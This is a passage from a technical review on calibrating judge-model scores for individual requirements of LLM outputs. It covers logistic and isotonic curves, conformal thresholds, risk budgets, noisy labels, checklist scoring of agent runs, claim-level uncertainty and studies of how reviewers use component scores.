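Derner tested ten other sets of costs by recalculating each decision from the stored probabilities, which don't depend on the costs. CATWAY kept its lead over the prompts in most comparisons. On one outside benchmark, however, halving the cost of questions gave the prompt that included the costs a lower average cost than CATWAY (0.112 against 0.159), even though that prompt still stated the old costs. Derner notes that such a test doesn't replace asking the people who run the robots what errors cost them.

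The component risks need the same test. With the costs unchanged, sending drafts unchecked becomes cheaper if the risk of naming someone is below 2.8% instead of the estimated 5%. The confidence interval from 100 drafts extends down to 1.6%, so the true risk could well be below 2.8%. Checking more drafts for names would therefore help the decision more than refining the costs.

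## Calibrating the component scores and the overall risk

Counting how many of 100 drafts name an employee gives a failure rate with a known margin of error, but a judge's probability for one finished draft has no such margin. If the judge gives a draft a 0.90 probability of complying with the ban on names, the expected loss from naming someone is 0.10 × 100, or 10, which is more than the loss of 6 from having the draft checked. If drafts with that score actually comply 97% of the time, the expected loss is 3, and the check may not be worth it. Calibration measures how often drafts with a given score comply and corrects the scores to match.

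### Turning a score into a probability

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Collect outputs that the judge has scored, and have people label each one as meeting the requirement or not.
2. Use some of these outputs to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities.
3. Test the curve on the remaining outputs.

Any curve looks good if you skip the last step. In the earlier example with ten outputs, replacing the stated risks with the observed failure rates brought the calibration error to zero, but only on the same ten outputs used to calculate those rates.

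A logistic curve has two parameters, a and b. If s is the judge's probability, the calibrated probability is

p = σ(a log(s/(1 − s)) + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Setting a below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5, and b moves all scores up or down. With a = 0.6 and b = −0.2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Fitting two parameters takes relatively few labels, but the curve fits badly if the true relationship has a different shape.

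An isotonic curve assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose people label 200 drafts for the goal of the board summary, 50 at each of four scores:

| Judge's score | Drafts that met the goal | Binned | Isotonic | Centred isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 33 of 50 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 31 of 50 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
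| 0.9 | 43 of 50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Binning replaces each score with the success rate of its group. In this example, it puts drafts scored 0.7 above drafts scored 0.8 because of a difference of two drafts, which could easily be chance. Isotonic regression merges the two groups, so they tie at 0.64. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues warn about the reordering in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025) and recommend centred isotonic regression. This method places the merged value at the middle of the merged scores and joins the points with sloping lines, which keeps the original order.

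*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compared ways of converting confidence scores into probabilities for more than 50 models. Binning gave the lowest calibration error, but it made the scores worse at ranking correct pieces of an output above incorrect ones.

Isotonic regression can correct very large errors in confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two kinds of confidence, a stated number and a yes/no probability, for three models on seven sets of questions. The Brier score (lower is better) improved in 41 of the 42 cases. For Qwen3-8B's yes/no probability on a set of hard factual questions, it fell from 0.601 to 0.028. Much of that gain probably came from adjusting for how rarely the model knows the answers to such questions, which does little to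 identify the ones it knows.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a request has ten independent requirements. The model meets each of them 95% of the time, but the judge scores each at 0.97. The table shows how the product changes as the number of requirements grows.

| Requirements | Product of the scores | True chance of meeting all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
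| 20 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

With ten requirements, each scored at 0.97 when the true probability of meeting it is 0.95, the stated overall risk is 0.26 and the true risk is 0.40, although each component's calibration error is only 0.02. Each extra requirement multiplies the ratio of the stated to the true probability of meeting all requirements by 0.97/0.95.

The errors grow like this because they are all in the same direction. If the judge scored five of the requirements at 0.97 and the other five at 0.93, the product would be 0.60, which is right. But when a single judge scores the whole list, the scores are likely to share a bias, since judges tend to be overconfident.

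A gap of 0.02 is also hard to detect. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval around 0.95 to plus or minus 0.02 takes about 460 labelled outputs for one requirement, or 4,600 labels for ten. About 50 outputs are enough to detect the gap between 0.60 and 0.74, which takes only 500 labels even if people label each output against all ten requirements.

### Calibrating the parts, the total or both

This is a reason to calibrate the total, but doing so also has drawbacks. Nobody seems to have compared the options experimentally, so the table below compares them based on how they work.

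| What we calibrate | Labels needed | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each type of requirement | a few hundred for each type, from any requests that include it | small shared biases, dependence and duplicates |
| Only the total | outputs labelled as meeting everything or not | wrong component risks, and wrong totals for unusual lists |
| Both | both kinds, from separate outputs | outputs with the same total but different weak points |

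A curve for the total corrects for dependence and duplicates without anyone having to identify them, but it treats all outputs with the same total alike. If a curve fitted to requests with ten requirements maps 0.74 to 0.60, it would also lower an accurate score of 0.74 to 0.60 for a request with a single requirement. Adding the number of requirements to the logistic curve as a second input would reduce this problem.

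If we calibrate only the total, we also can't calculate an expected loss, because that requires the risk of each failure separately. For the board summary, the company can't tell from a well-calibrated 24% chance that something is wrong whether to expect a summary that is too long or one that names an employee.

It is probably best to calibrate the component scores first, because in Lin and colleagues' experiment with chains of questions, overconfidence in single answers caused far more of the error in the product than dependence between answers did. We can then compare the new totals with a few dozen fresh outputs and fit a second curve only if a clear gap remains. The outputs for the second curve have to be new because the component scores will look too accurate on the outputs used to fit them.

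### One draft or the model's success rate

Labels can describe a single draft or the model's success rate on a request. Yang and colleagues distinguish response calibration, which compares a score with whether one particular output is correct, from capability calibration, which compares it with μ, the share of outputs that would be correct if the model answered the same query repeatedly.

The choice of target changes what counts as an error. Suppose a model stays within the word limit in 80% of its drafts, and we give every draft a score of 0.8. Compared with the success rate, the score has no error. Compared with individual drafts, its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. Yang and colleagues prove the general relation for scores that depend only on the query:

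capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − average of μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the randomness of the outputs, which no score made before generation can remove.

To see whether the difference matters, they estimated μ from 100 responses to each question and used it to predict how often at least one of k attempts would be correct, which is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. For Qwen3-8B on a set of maths problems, with 64 attempts, predictions based on whether one response was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for predictions from a probe that used only the question. A single response is a poor guide because a problem that the model solves on 10% of attempts usually gets a prediction of zero, even though 64 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one.

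The researchers also divided a fixed number of attempts among the questions, giving more to those where extra attempts would help most. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the same maths problems, dividing attempts using either the probe or the model's stated confidence worked better than dividing them equally. Both tasks favour capability calibration by design, since they use quantities calculated from μ. The results show that capability calibration and response calibration aren't interchangeable, and Yang and colleagues recommend response calibration for judging a single output.

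The experiments used whole answers, but the same division should apply to individual requirements. An estimate made before generation should predict the model's success rate on the requirement, while a score for a finished draft should predict whether that draft meets it. If we fitted the judge's curve to success rates, a draft that names the shift manager would still get a probability close to 0.95, because the model's other drafts rarely name anyone.

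The two targets also need different labelled data. To measure success rates, we need many labelled drafts for each request. For finished drafts, one label per draft is enough, but the drafts should come from many requests.

Success rates for separate requirements aren't enough to predict the benefit of writing several drafts. If one draft has a 0.76 chance of meeting every requirement, three independent drafts have a 1 − 0.24³, or about 0.99, chance of including at least one that does. Calculating the chance that at least one draft meets each requirement, then multiplying those chances, would count a set of drafts as a success if one met the goal and another left out the names, even if no draft did both.

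### How KnowNo sets its threshold

Sometimes we don't need an accurate probability for every draft, only a limit on how often the system fails. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, get such a limit for robots with a method called conformal prediction. Their system, KnowNo, might receive the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. It then works as follows:

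1. A language model lists four possible next actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

We set the threshold using N example scenarios with known correct actions. For each example, we calculate κ, which is one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct action. If we allow the robot to fail in a share ε of tasks, we sort the values of κ from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The threshold is one minus that value.

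With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, this is the 341st value. Suppose it is 0.78, so the threshold is 0.22. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the prediction set, so the robot asks for help.

This works because a new scenario is equally likely to fall at any position among the 401 values of κ. The chance that it falls within the first 341 positions, so that the correct action stays in, is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This bound holds however accurate the model's probabilities are, and poor probabilities only make the robot ask more often.

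The guarantee's main assumptions are that the example scenarios and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the person chooses correctly when asked. The 85% is an average over all the sets of examples we might have collected. To be 99% sure that one particular set of 400 gives at least 85%, Ren and colleagues use a stricter ε, which by their formula would be about 0.11 here.

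The failure limit covers all tasks, including those where a person helped. If the robot asks for help in 60 of 100 tasks, all 15 permitted failures could be among the 40 it did alone.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step, and set the threshold from those scores. The minimum is a poor estimate of the chance that every step succeeds, but they use it only to rank the examples. Since each example is a complete task, dependence between the steps doesn't break the guarantee.

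The same idea could work for lists of requirements, although this is untested. We would score N drafts that are known to have failed, using each draft's lowest satisfaction probability, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold would be the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and we would accept only drafts that score above it. If a new draft breaks a requirement, we would then accept it with a probability of at most ε.

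This limits the share of bad drafts that we accept, which is different from the share of accepted drafts that are bad. If 24% of drafts are bad and we accept 5% of those, 1.2% of all drafts are both bad and accepted. If half of all drafts pass the threshold, 2.4% of the accepted ones are bad.

### A risk budget for each request

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) limits the failure rate for each request separately. It treats a hallucination as the violation of an explicit constraint, such as factual consistency or compliance with a policy, and an output fails if it violates any constraint. Each request has a risk budget ε, the highest failure rate the user will accept.

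The system samples outputs one by one and checks each against the constraints. After n outputs, it compares the observed failure rate with the budget, using the margin

r = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion, 0.05 in the experiments. If the failure rate plus r is within the budget, the system approves the request and returns the next output. If the failure rate minus r is above the budget, it refuses. If it reaches the maximum number of samples without deciding, it also gives no answer.

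Mohandas argues that a confidence threshold can't be relied on to reduce failures, even when the confidence is calibrated. A model that fails 10% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every output is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can lower its failure rate.

The experiments give little support for the method in practice. Llama 3.3 70B answered short factual questions with a budget of 0.4, which allows two of every five outputs to fail. The system approved all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. It took an average of 9.3 samples for the easy questions and 6.1 for the hard ones. Both averages are too low for the formula, which at this budget requires at least 17 samples to approve a request, even if none fails, and at least 7 to refuse one.

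A strict budget needs far more samples. For a limit of 5%, the formula requires about 1,220 outputs without a single failure, while an exact calculation requires only 59 if we fix the number in advance. The formula requires more partly because it allows us to stop at any time, and partly because it uses a general bound that doesn't account for how little the outcomes vary when failures are rare.

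If a reliable check exists for every constraint, the company could instead send a draft that passed. The test makes more sense for a request that runs unchanged many times. The board summary has a new incident report each time, so the company would have to run the test again for each request.

The paper also describes a version that assigns a loss to each violation and limits how often an output's total loss exceeds a chosen level. With the losses used for the board summary, the company could require that at most 2% of drafts have a total loss above 50. This would limit how often drafts name employees, but not how often they are too long.

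| Method | What it limits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration curve | nothing, but stated probabilities match frequencies on average | new outputs resemble the labelled ones |
| KnowNo | failures over all new tasks, including those with help | new tasks resemble the examples, and people answer correctly |
| Risk budget | failures of one model on one request | independent samples and a reliable check for every constraint |

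### Rare failures, new requirements and new models

Rare failures are the hardest to calibrate because each one takes many labels to find. A conformal threshold that lets through at most 5% of failing drafts requires at least 19 failing drafts for calibration. If 2% of drafts name someone, people would have to read about 950 drafts to find 19 that do.

We can find failures faster by labelling suspicious drafts first, but we then have to correct the estimated failure rate for how we chose them. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 drafts. People label all 50, along with a random 100 of the other 950, and find a name in 20 of the flagged drafts and 1 of the others. Each of the 100 randomly chosen drafts represents 9.5 drafts, so the estimated failure rate is (20 + 9.5)/1,000, or about 3%. Without the correction it would be 21/150, or 14%. The corrected estimate is still very uncertain, because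 about a third of it depends on a single draft.

A new type of requirement has no labels, so we could begin with the curve of a similar type, for example using the curve for a ban on names for a ban on job titles, and have people check the first few dozen outputs. This may not work well. Amit and colleagues ranked several confidence scores by how well they performed on the paper's own tasks and on two other benchmarks. The ranking on the paper's tasks agreed fairly well with the ranking on competition maths problems (a correlation of 0.68 for AUROC), but only weakly with the ranking on multiple-choice exam questions.

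A calibration curve can also become wrong when the model changes. Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that a reliability estimate holds only for the model and the kinds of inputs that produced it, and they recommend estimating it again after every change. When a task is split into requirements, this applies to both the model that writes the drafts and the judge.

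If only the writing model changes, we may be able to adjust the old curve. We have to assume that the judge scores good drafts as before, and bad drafts too, so that only the proportion of good ones is different. Then

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose a judge's score meant a 0.90 chance of compliance when 80% of drafts complied, but only 50% of a new model's drafts comply. The base odds of compliance have fallen by a factor of 4, from 80/20 to 50/50. The odds for that score therefore fall from 9 to 2.25, which is a 0.69 chance of compliance.

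To notice such changes, someone has to keep labelling a random sample of drafts, including those that the system would have accepted. Samani and Atkeson give the example of a system that stops checking a model's plans once they prove mostly valid, and so would not detect it if they got worse. They also suggest giving less weight to older results if the model may change without notice.

### Labels from a fallible judge

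A model could supply the missing labels, but the curve would then show how often that model approves outputs rather than how often they are correct. Samani and Atkeson describe a study in which GPT-4 assessed 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones, so it rated 92% of the plans valid when only 55% were.

If people relabel a random sample, we can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the overall success rate:

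true rate = (accepted share − f) / (t − f)

The share of good outputs that the judge accepts is t, and the share of bad ones it accepts is f. For the plans, the corrected value is (0.92 − 0.84)/(0.98 − 0.84), which gives 0.55 when computed from the unrounded inputs. But with a judge this poor, a small error in f changes the result a lot. If we had estimated f as 0.80 instead of 0.84, the result would have been 0.66.

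When failures are rare, even a good judge can produce failure labels that are mostly wrong. Suppose 2% of drafts fail by naming someone, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. Then 6.8% of the drafts are labeled as failures, and nearly three quarters of those labels are mistakes. A conformal threshold based on those drafts would mostly reflect drafts that named no one.

Wrong labels also distort the measures that we use to compare scores. Amit and colleagues show that if a share η of labels is wrong at random, and there are equally many correct and incorrect outputs, then

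measured AUROC ≈ A − η(2A − 1)

where A is the true AUROC. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect score appears to have an AUROC of 0.90, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74. Random mistakes therefore make good scores look more alike than they are.

Labeling mistakes that aren't random can make a judge seem more accurate than it is. Suppose the same judge supplies both the labels and the scores. If it overlooks a name in a draft, it gives the draft a high score and also labels it as compliant. Because the score and the label agree, the mistake isn't counted as an error.

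### What error-free labels make measurable

Amit and colleagues avoid the problem by using SALT, a benchmark of tasks that each have exactly one correct long output. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting what a program prints, and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its complement. A program generates the tasks and their answers, so it can label every small piece of an output by comparing text. The pieces are "atoms", such as one number in a matrix, and lines, such as one row.

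Confidence scores based on token probabilities rank lines better than they rank atoms when checked against the labels. Within a single output, the AUROC for atoms was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, so the scores were often little better than guessing at which number was wrong. If the labels were noisy, it would be hard to tell whether the poor results came from the scores or the labels.

They also show that, with average token probability as the confidence, the calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of an output to over 0.5 near the end. A single calibration curve for the whole output would therefore set confidence too low for the early parts or too high for the late ones. In the board summary, this could affect the "actions" field, which comes last.

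Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking correct pieces above incorrect ones. The size of this effect is unclear, since the main text reports a 23.3% fall in AUROC while an appendix gives a median fall of about 5% for models trained to reason. Calibration improved, but a statistical analysis attributed this to the higher accuracy. Either way, it makes sense to fit a new curve after switching on reasoning.

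The most useful experiment for requirements tested whether one error causes others. In the DNA task, each letter depends only on the matching letter in the input, so an earlier mistake doesn't change what the next letter should be. The researchers edited what a model had written so far and had it continue. Adding mistakes made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting existing mistakes helped, but by less. Failures can therefore occur together because earlier errors in the output make later ones more likely, even when the parts of the task are otherwise unrelated.

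SALT's labels are error-free only under its strict rule, which compares pieces by position. If a model leaves out one item, everything after it counts as wrong, even if the rest of the list is correct. Allowing for these shifts raised the measured accuracy, especially on the logic task. The rule may also explain part of the poor ranking of atoms, since being one place too early should not lower a model's confidence in a correct item.

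The tasks contain no soft requirements, which rarely have a single correct answer. But hard requirements can be labelled almost as cleanly. A company could write practice requests with only hard requirements, have the judge score them as if no program could check them, and compare the resulting risks with the programs' results. This would show whether the product, the curves and the thresholds work when the labels are right. It wouldn't show how well the judge recognises a summary that serves the board. Measuring that still requires labels from people who know what the board needs.

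## Whether splitting improves error detection and human review

Listing requirements, judging them one by one and calibrating the results takes far more work than asking a judge model for a single number. No published study seems to carry out every step, from splitting a user's request to calibrating an overall risk, and compare the result with a single score. The closest studies cover only some of the steps. One splits tasks into requirements but records only whether each was met. Others split the answer into claims or split the model's reasoning, as *ChainUQ* (2026) does.

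### Checklists for agent runs

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) compares checklists with a single overall score for evaluating the work of AI agents. It uses SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks in which agents use software tools. Each run produces a log, and the benchmark's official tests label the run as a pass or a fail, so a good scoring method should give higher scores to runs that passed.

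Their method has three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a checklist for the task, using its instructions and the official tests. The lists have 4 to 15 items, and each item has to quote the instructions.
2. GPT-5.4-mini reads the log of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain", which means that the log doesn't settle it.
3. The score is the share of "yes" among the items marked "yes" or "no".

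The score is the mean of the verdicts, without probabilities or weights. The researchers compared it with four other scores from the same judge model. TICK is an earlier method in which a model writes yes/no questions for each instruction.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Checklist written for the task | 0.689 |
| One overall score from 0 to 10 | 0.619 |
| The same five questions for every task | 0.613 |
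| TICK, reworded for agent runs | 0.610 |
| TICK as published | 0.598 |

The five fixed questions and both versions of TICK did slightly worse than the overall score, so splitting alone didn't help. Only the new checklists did better, but their advantage is uncertain. On runs that both methods scored, the paper reports an advantage of 0.056 over the overall score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118. (The two values in the table differ by 0.070, probably because they come from slightly different sets of runs.) The other comparisons are even rougher, because each method scored a different selection of runs.

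The model that wrote the new checklists had also seen the official tests, and 82.3% of the 713 checklist items corresponded to a test that helped decide the label. Most users can't provide that advantage. Someone who asks for a board summary doesn't supply tests, so TICK is a better guide to what splitting would achieve there, and its results give no reason to expect better error detection.

Splitting did better when compared with human judgements. Five annotators compared runs of the same task, using 96 runs from 12 tasks. The new checklists agreed with their preferences in 73% of the pairs, TICK in 69%, the overall score in 61% and the fixed questions in 57%. TICK may do better here because both runs in a pair are scored with the same list. Meeting six items out of eight can mean very different things on two different lists. But the annotators were judging progress, not success. From the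 logs alone, they rated failed runs almost as highly as successful ones (7.9 against 8.9 out of 10).

A fixed template of goal, constraints and format will probably do no better than one overall score if it supplies the questions, such as "Did the output respect the constraints?", because these resemble the five fixed questions. The template is more promising as a guide for writing specific questions, such as whether the summary has at most 120 words.

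Sorting requirements into fixed categories could also help find gaps in a finished list. Qin and colleagues used five categories this way, including computation and validation. The categories covered 99.4% of the tasks' requirements, but only 79.6% after the researchers removed some of the definitions. Similarly, a list for the board summary with nothing under "format" would be worth checking again.

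The evidence and the judge also limit a checklist's accuracy, and no rule for combining verdicts can correct errors in either. In one failed run, the log supported all nine items, but the official tests rejected the saved file. When a run counted as successful only if no item got a "no", the result matched the official outcome in just 66.4% of runs. When the researchers replaced the decisive evidence for an item with a wrong value, the judge still answered "yes" in about 22% of 218 cases.

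Splitting replaces one graded rating with several yes/no checks, which could make the judge's confidence more informative. This experiment did not test that because the judge gave no probabilities. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge model's confidence predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.839 and 0.740 on two sets of yes/no checks, but only 0.599 and 0.550 on two sets of graded ratings. The checks and ratings came from different datasets, though, so the difference may be due more to the tasks than to the type of question.

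### Splitting answers into claims

The best evidence that splitting can beat a single score for the whole response comes from factual writing. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and facts about scientific and geographical topics, then split the answers into sentences or claims. Our method instead splits the request into requirements.

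Their simplest good method samples m further answers to the same prompt. A small classifier then estimates the probability that each of them entails a given claim:

confidence in a claim = (1/m) Σ P(answer k entails the claim), summed over the m answers

The researchers averaged the claim scores to get a score for the whole answer, then compared it with scores computed without splitting the answer. For the biographies, the table gives the correlation between each score and the share of the answer that was true, averaged over the five models.

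| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Claims, by entailment | 0.67 |
| Whole answer, by similarity of wording and meaning (BERTScore) | 0.59 |
| Sentences, by entailment | 0.41 |
| Whole answer, by semantic entropy | 0.37 |

Splitting answers into claims helped, but splitting them into sentences worked less well than comparing whole answers with BERTScore. The advantage of using claims also depended on the topic. On the scientific and geographical questions, the scores generally did worse, and for GPT-4o-mini a whole-answer score had the highest correlation.

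The target favours claim-level scoring because it is the average of a model's grades for each claim in the answer, so an average of claim scores has the right form to predict it. This also helps explain why using the lowest claim score instead of the average reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17, since an answer with one false claim out of 25 is still 96% true. The minimum could do much better for requirements, because an output that breaks one requirement out of four has failed the request.

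The researchers also tested Farquhar and colleagues' approach of turning each claim into a question. Correct answers can differ, and this problem with whole responses can return after splitting. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a natural question is what her profession was, but "comedian" and "writer" are also correct. This method distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65, compared with 0.67 to 0.79 for entailment. Differing correct answers would also be a problem if we split off the goal of the board summary and measured how much the drafts disagree about it.

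### Repeating the request instead

A simpler alternative is to run the request several times and see whether the result changes. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measure this change, which they call answer instability, by sampling five outputs, extracting a short final answer from each, and computing the entropy of the answers. They take the most common answer as the model's answer. The method requires no token probabilities, labelled data or list of requirements.

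The test covered four models on 50 arithmetic problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 requests with a constraint, such as listing three colours as a JSON array. Of the 520 combinations of model and prompt, 421 gave the same answer in all five samples, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. When the samples disagreed, 61.6% of the answers were wrong. Using only the unanimous answers would raise accuracy from 80.6% to 90.5% but leave 19% of the prompts unanswered.

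Forty of the 101 errors were unanimous, so instability can't detect them. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token probabilities could in principle catch some of them, because a model can repeat an answer while assigning it a low probability.

Instability did best on the requests with constraints, with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.680 on arithmetic and 0.656 on multiple choice. But for the constrained requests, a program checked whether each output met the constraint, and its verdict was used as the output's "answer". The method therefore already had the requirement and a reliable check for it, so this result doesn't show that we can do without requirements. The majority of the five verdicts apparently also determined whether the model was counted as right, in which case counting the passes would have predicted the errors perfectly.

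Arana and colleagues also tried repairing unstable answers by asking the model again and telling it to reason step by step. They report that this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%, and that repairing every answer raised it to 100% but used 29% more tokens than repairing only the unstable ones. I would not base plans on these figures.

Counting every repaired answer as correct gives exactly these figures, since 381 correct unanimous answers and 99 repaired ones make 480 out of 520, or 92.3%. Perfect repairs are hard to believe for GPT-4o-mini, which had answered only 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

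For short answers, instability is still a useful warning that is easy to check. The board summary has no short final answer, so to measure instability we would have to mark each requirement as "met" or "not met" in each draft, which means splitting the request.

### What a component score makes possible

Even if splitting detects no more failures than a single score, it can help people respond to them. With only a single score, the options are to accept the output, try again, or send it to a person. As Taparia and colleagues point out, a single score can flag an uncertain output but can't diagnose the problem, whereas component scores allow a response that fits it.

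| Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Broken JSON | reformat the text |
| Too many words | have the model shorten the draft |
| Unclear whether the ban covers job titles | ask the user |
| Doubtful fact about the incident | look it up in the report |
| Unclear whether the summary serves the board | send it to a person |

How much this saves depends on which requirements fail. Of the 24 drafts that failed in the earlier set of 100, 15 missed the goal, and two others met the goal and the word limit but named someone. That leaves at most seven that needed only shortening or reformatting. Programs can find those seven without probabilities, so any benefit from the judge's component scores has to come from the other 17.

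If we know which part is doubtful, we can also change only that part. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. We can't delete a requirement this way, and a targeted revision helps only if the judge has found the real fault. In the DeCRIM experiments, revision didn't improve the results when a weak model wrote the list of requirements and judged its own answers.

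### The cost in model calls

The amount of extra computation that splitting requires depends mostly on how we score the parts. The table lists the extra model calls for one finished output, except in the last row, which covers an estimate made before generation. The figures for claims use the formulas from Bouchard and colleagues and their average of about 25 claims per answer.

| Method | Extra model calls |
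|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole output | 1 |
| Board summary: one list, two soft requirements judged separately | 3 |
| Answer instability with five samples | 4 |
| Claims by entailment, five samples | 6 |
| Claims by entailment, ten samples | 11 |
| Claims by a graph of which answers support them, ten samples | 31 |
| Claims turned into questions, six answers to each | 176 |
| Board summary: pass rates from 20 drafts | 61 |

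The graph method needs 31 calls because a model also has to split every sampled answer into claims and merge the lists. It was rarely much better than simple entailment, which gained little from more than five samples. The method for claims that required the most computation was also the least accurate of the three.

Some calls take less compute than others, since only the judge of the goal has to read the whole incident report. The entailment method also needs the small classifier to make 125 comparisons for five samples. But a company that sends the same request every month needs to write the list only once.

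Three calls for the board summary are affordable, but the same three calls could be used to judge the whole output three times. Averaging those judgements might also improve the single score, so a fair test of splitting has to give both methods the same number of calls.

### How people use more detailed uncertainty

More detailed uncertainty estimates don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimates. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded by how uncertain the model was about them. The step scores are the closest to component scores.

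| Display | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, though a warning should make them agree less. Showing either a single score or a score for each step made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays changed accuracy significantly.

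Step scores also led people to check less. People who saw them clicked on a source for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% when no uncertainty was shown, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. With step scores, people searched for 33.9% of the questions that the model got wrong and only 15.7% of those it got right. When no uncertainty was shown, these two rates did not differ significantly. The step scores may have helped people skip unnecessary searches, but they did not make people's answers more accurate.

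The study can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of how each display worked. The model generated the step scores and the single score as text, while the shading came from token probabilities. The step scores also appeared in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, which may have persuaded people by itself. The researchers deliberately kept the model's overconfident estimates, so better calibrated scores might have had a different effect.

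*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use detailed scores better when they also get help deciding what to do. The system lists the doubtful parts of a long answer in order of priority, explains each doubt and suggests a response, such as searching for a source or asking the model to clarify. In the comparison condition, people saw only a label of low, medium or high support beside each sentence. Both versions used the same calibrated scoring model for words and sentences.

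Eighteen people used both versions to check an answer before passing it to a teammate, with only five checks allowed. With U-Lens, they spent an average of 0.13 checks on parts that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the teammate. Their judgements about the parts they checked were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

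The experiment suggests that how the component scores are presented to people matters a lot. It doesn't show that splitting helps, because both versions split the answer. For the board summary, a reviewer would probably find the note "Check whether the plant is still shut; the draft doesn't mention it" more useful than four probabilities.

### The comparison still needed

To find out whether splitting a request improves error detection, we need to score the same outputs with and without splitting, using the same labels and the same budget. Such a study could run as follows:

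1. Collect several outputs for each of a few hundred real requests.
2. Have people write the requirements and label the outputs without seeing any model's list.
3. Have one judge model score every output as a whole, several times, and average the scores.
4. Have the same judge score the requirements from a model's list, with the same total number of calls, including the call that writes the list.
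5. Calibrate both scores on the same labelled outputs and compare them on new requests.

Scoring the outputs again with the list that people wrote would show whether any problem comes from the model's list or from splitting itself. If the human list beats the whole-output score but the model's list doesn't, the model is bad at splitting requests. If neither does, splitting may not be worth the effort, at least with that judge. A fixed template and the number of requirements would also be useful baselines because both take little extra work.

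The comparison needs results within each request as well as across all requests. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that a pooled AUROC mixes the difficulty of the task with the quality of the attempt. Suppose nine of ten drafts succeed on an easy request and one of ten succeeds on a hard request. A score that assigns the same low risk to every easy draft and the same high risk to every hard draft has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC within each request is 0.50, so it can't help choose which draft to send.

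AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a company uses only one, so *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) also reports the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches at least 90% of the errors. For the board summary, that rate is the share of good drafts a person would have to read to catch at least 90% of the bad ones.

The study would need about 2.3 times as many tasks as the one on agent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage from splitting. This assumes that the true advantage is 0.056 and that results vary as much between tasks as they did in the agent-run study.

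A second experiment would test how component scores affect reviewers. Reviewers would get the same drafts and the same amount of time, and would see either a single risk score or the component scores behind it, in equally simple displays. The experiment would compare how many bad drafts they let through and how many good ones they hold back with each type of score.
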